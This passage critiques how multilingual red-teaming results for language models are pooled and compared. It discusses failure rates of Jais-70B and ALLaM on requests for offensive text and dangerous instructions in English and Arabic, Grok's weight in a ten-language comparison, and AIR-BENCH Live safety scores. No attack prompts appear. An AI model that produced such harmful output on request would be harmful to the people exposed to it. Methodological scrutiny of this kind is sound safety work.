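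In a similar example from *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) tested two models, Jais-70B and ALLaM, in English and Arabic. Each model received 73 requests for offensive text and 73 for dangerous instructions in each language. Across both models and both request types, the failure rate was 57.2% in English and 54.8% in Arabic (p = 0.56).

| Model and type of request | English | Arabic |
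|---|---|---|
| Jais-70B, offensive text | 76.7% | 58.9% |
| Jais-70B, dangerous instructions | 61.6% | 65.8% |
| ALLaM, offensive text | 61.6% | 63.0% |
| ALLaM, dangerous instructions | 28.8% | 31.5% |

Alotaibi and colleagues conclude that the effect of language depends on the model and the type of content. Jais-70B's failure rate for offensive text is 18 points lower in Arabic, while the other three rates are slightly higher. With 73 requests in each cell, those three increases could easily be due to chance. Even the 18-point drop has a p-value of about 0.02, or 0.09 after Holm's correction for four tests. The table shows how pooling can hide opposite effects, but it is not good evidence that language had opposite effects here.

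Pooling results across models can also mislead. Across the 61 configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested, English had the highest failure rate of the ten languages, largely because 16 of the configurations were Grok models, which failed on 22% of the English prompts. With fewer Grok models in the test, another language might have had the highest rate, even with every model behaving the same way.

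An average over languages can also include English itself, which makes every gap look smaller. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares the safety scores of 14 models in English with their average scores over four languages, one of which is English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, a difference of 0.12. Its average in the other three languages must have been about 0.49, which is 0.16 below its English score. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores both in English and overall. The other 12 models dropped by only 0.03 on average, but this figure combines large drops like Gemini's with small increases for GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models.
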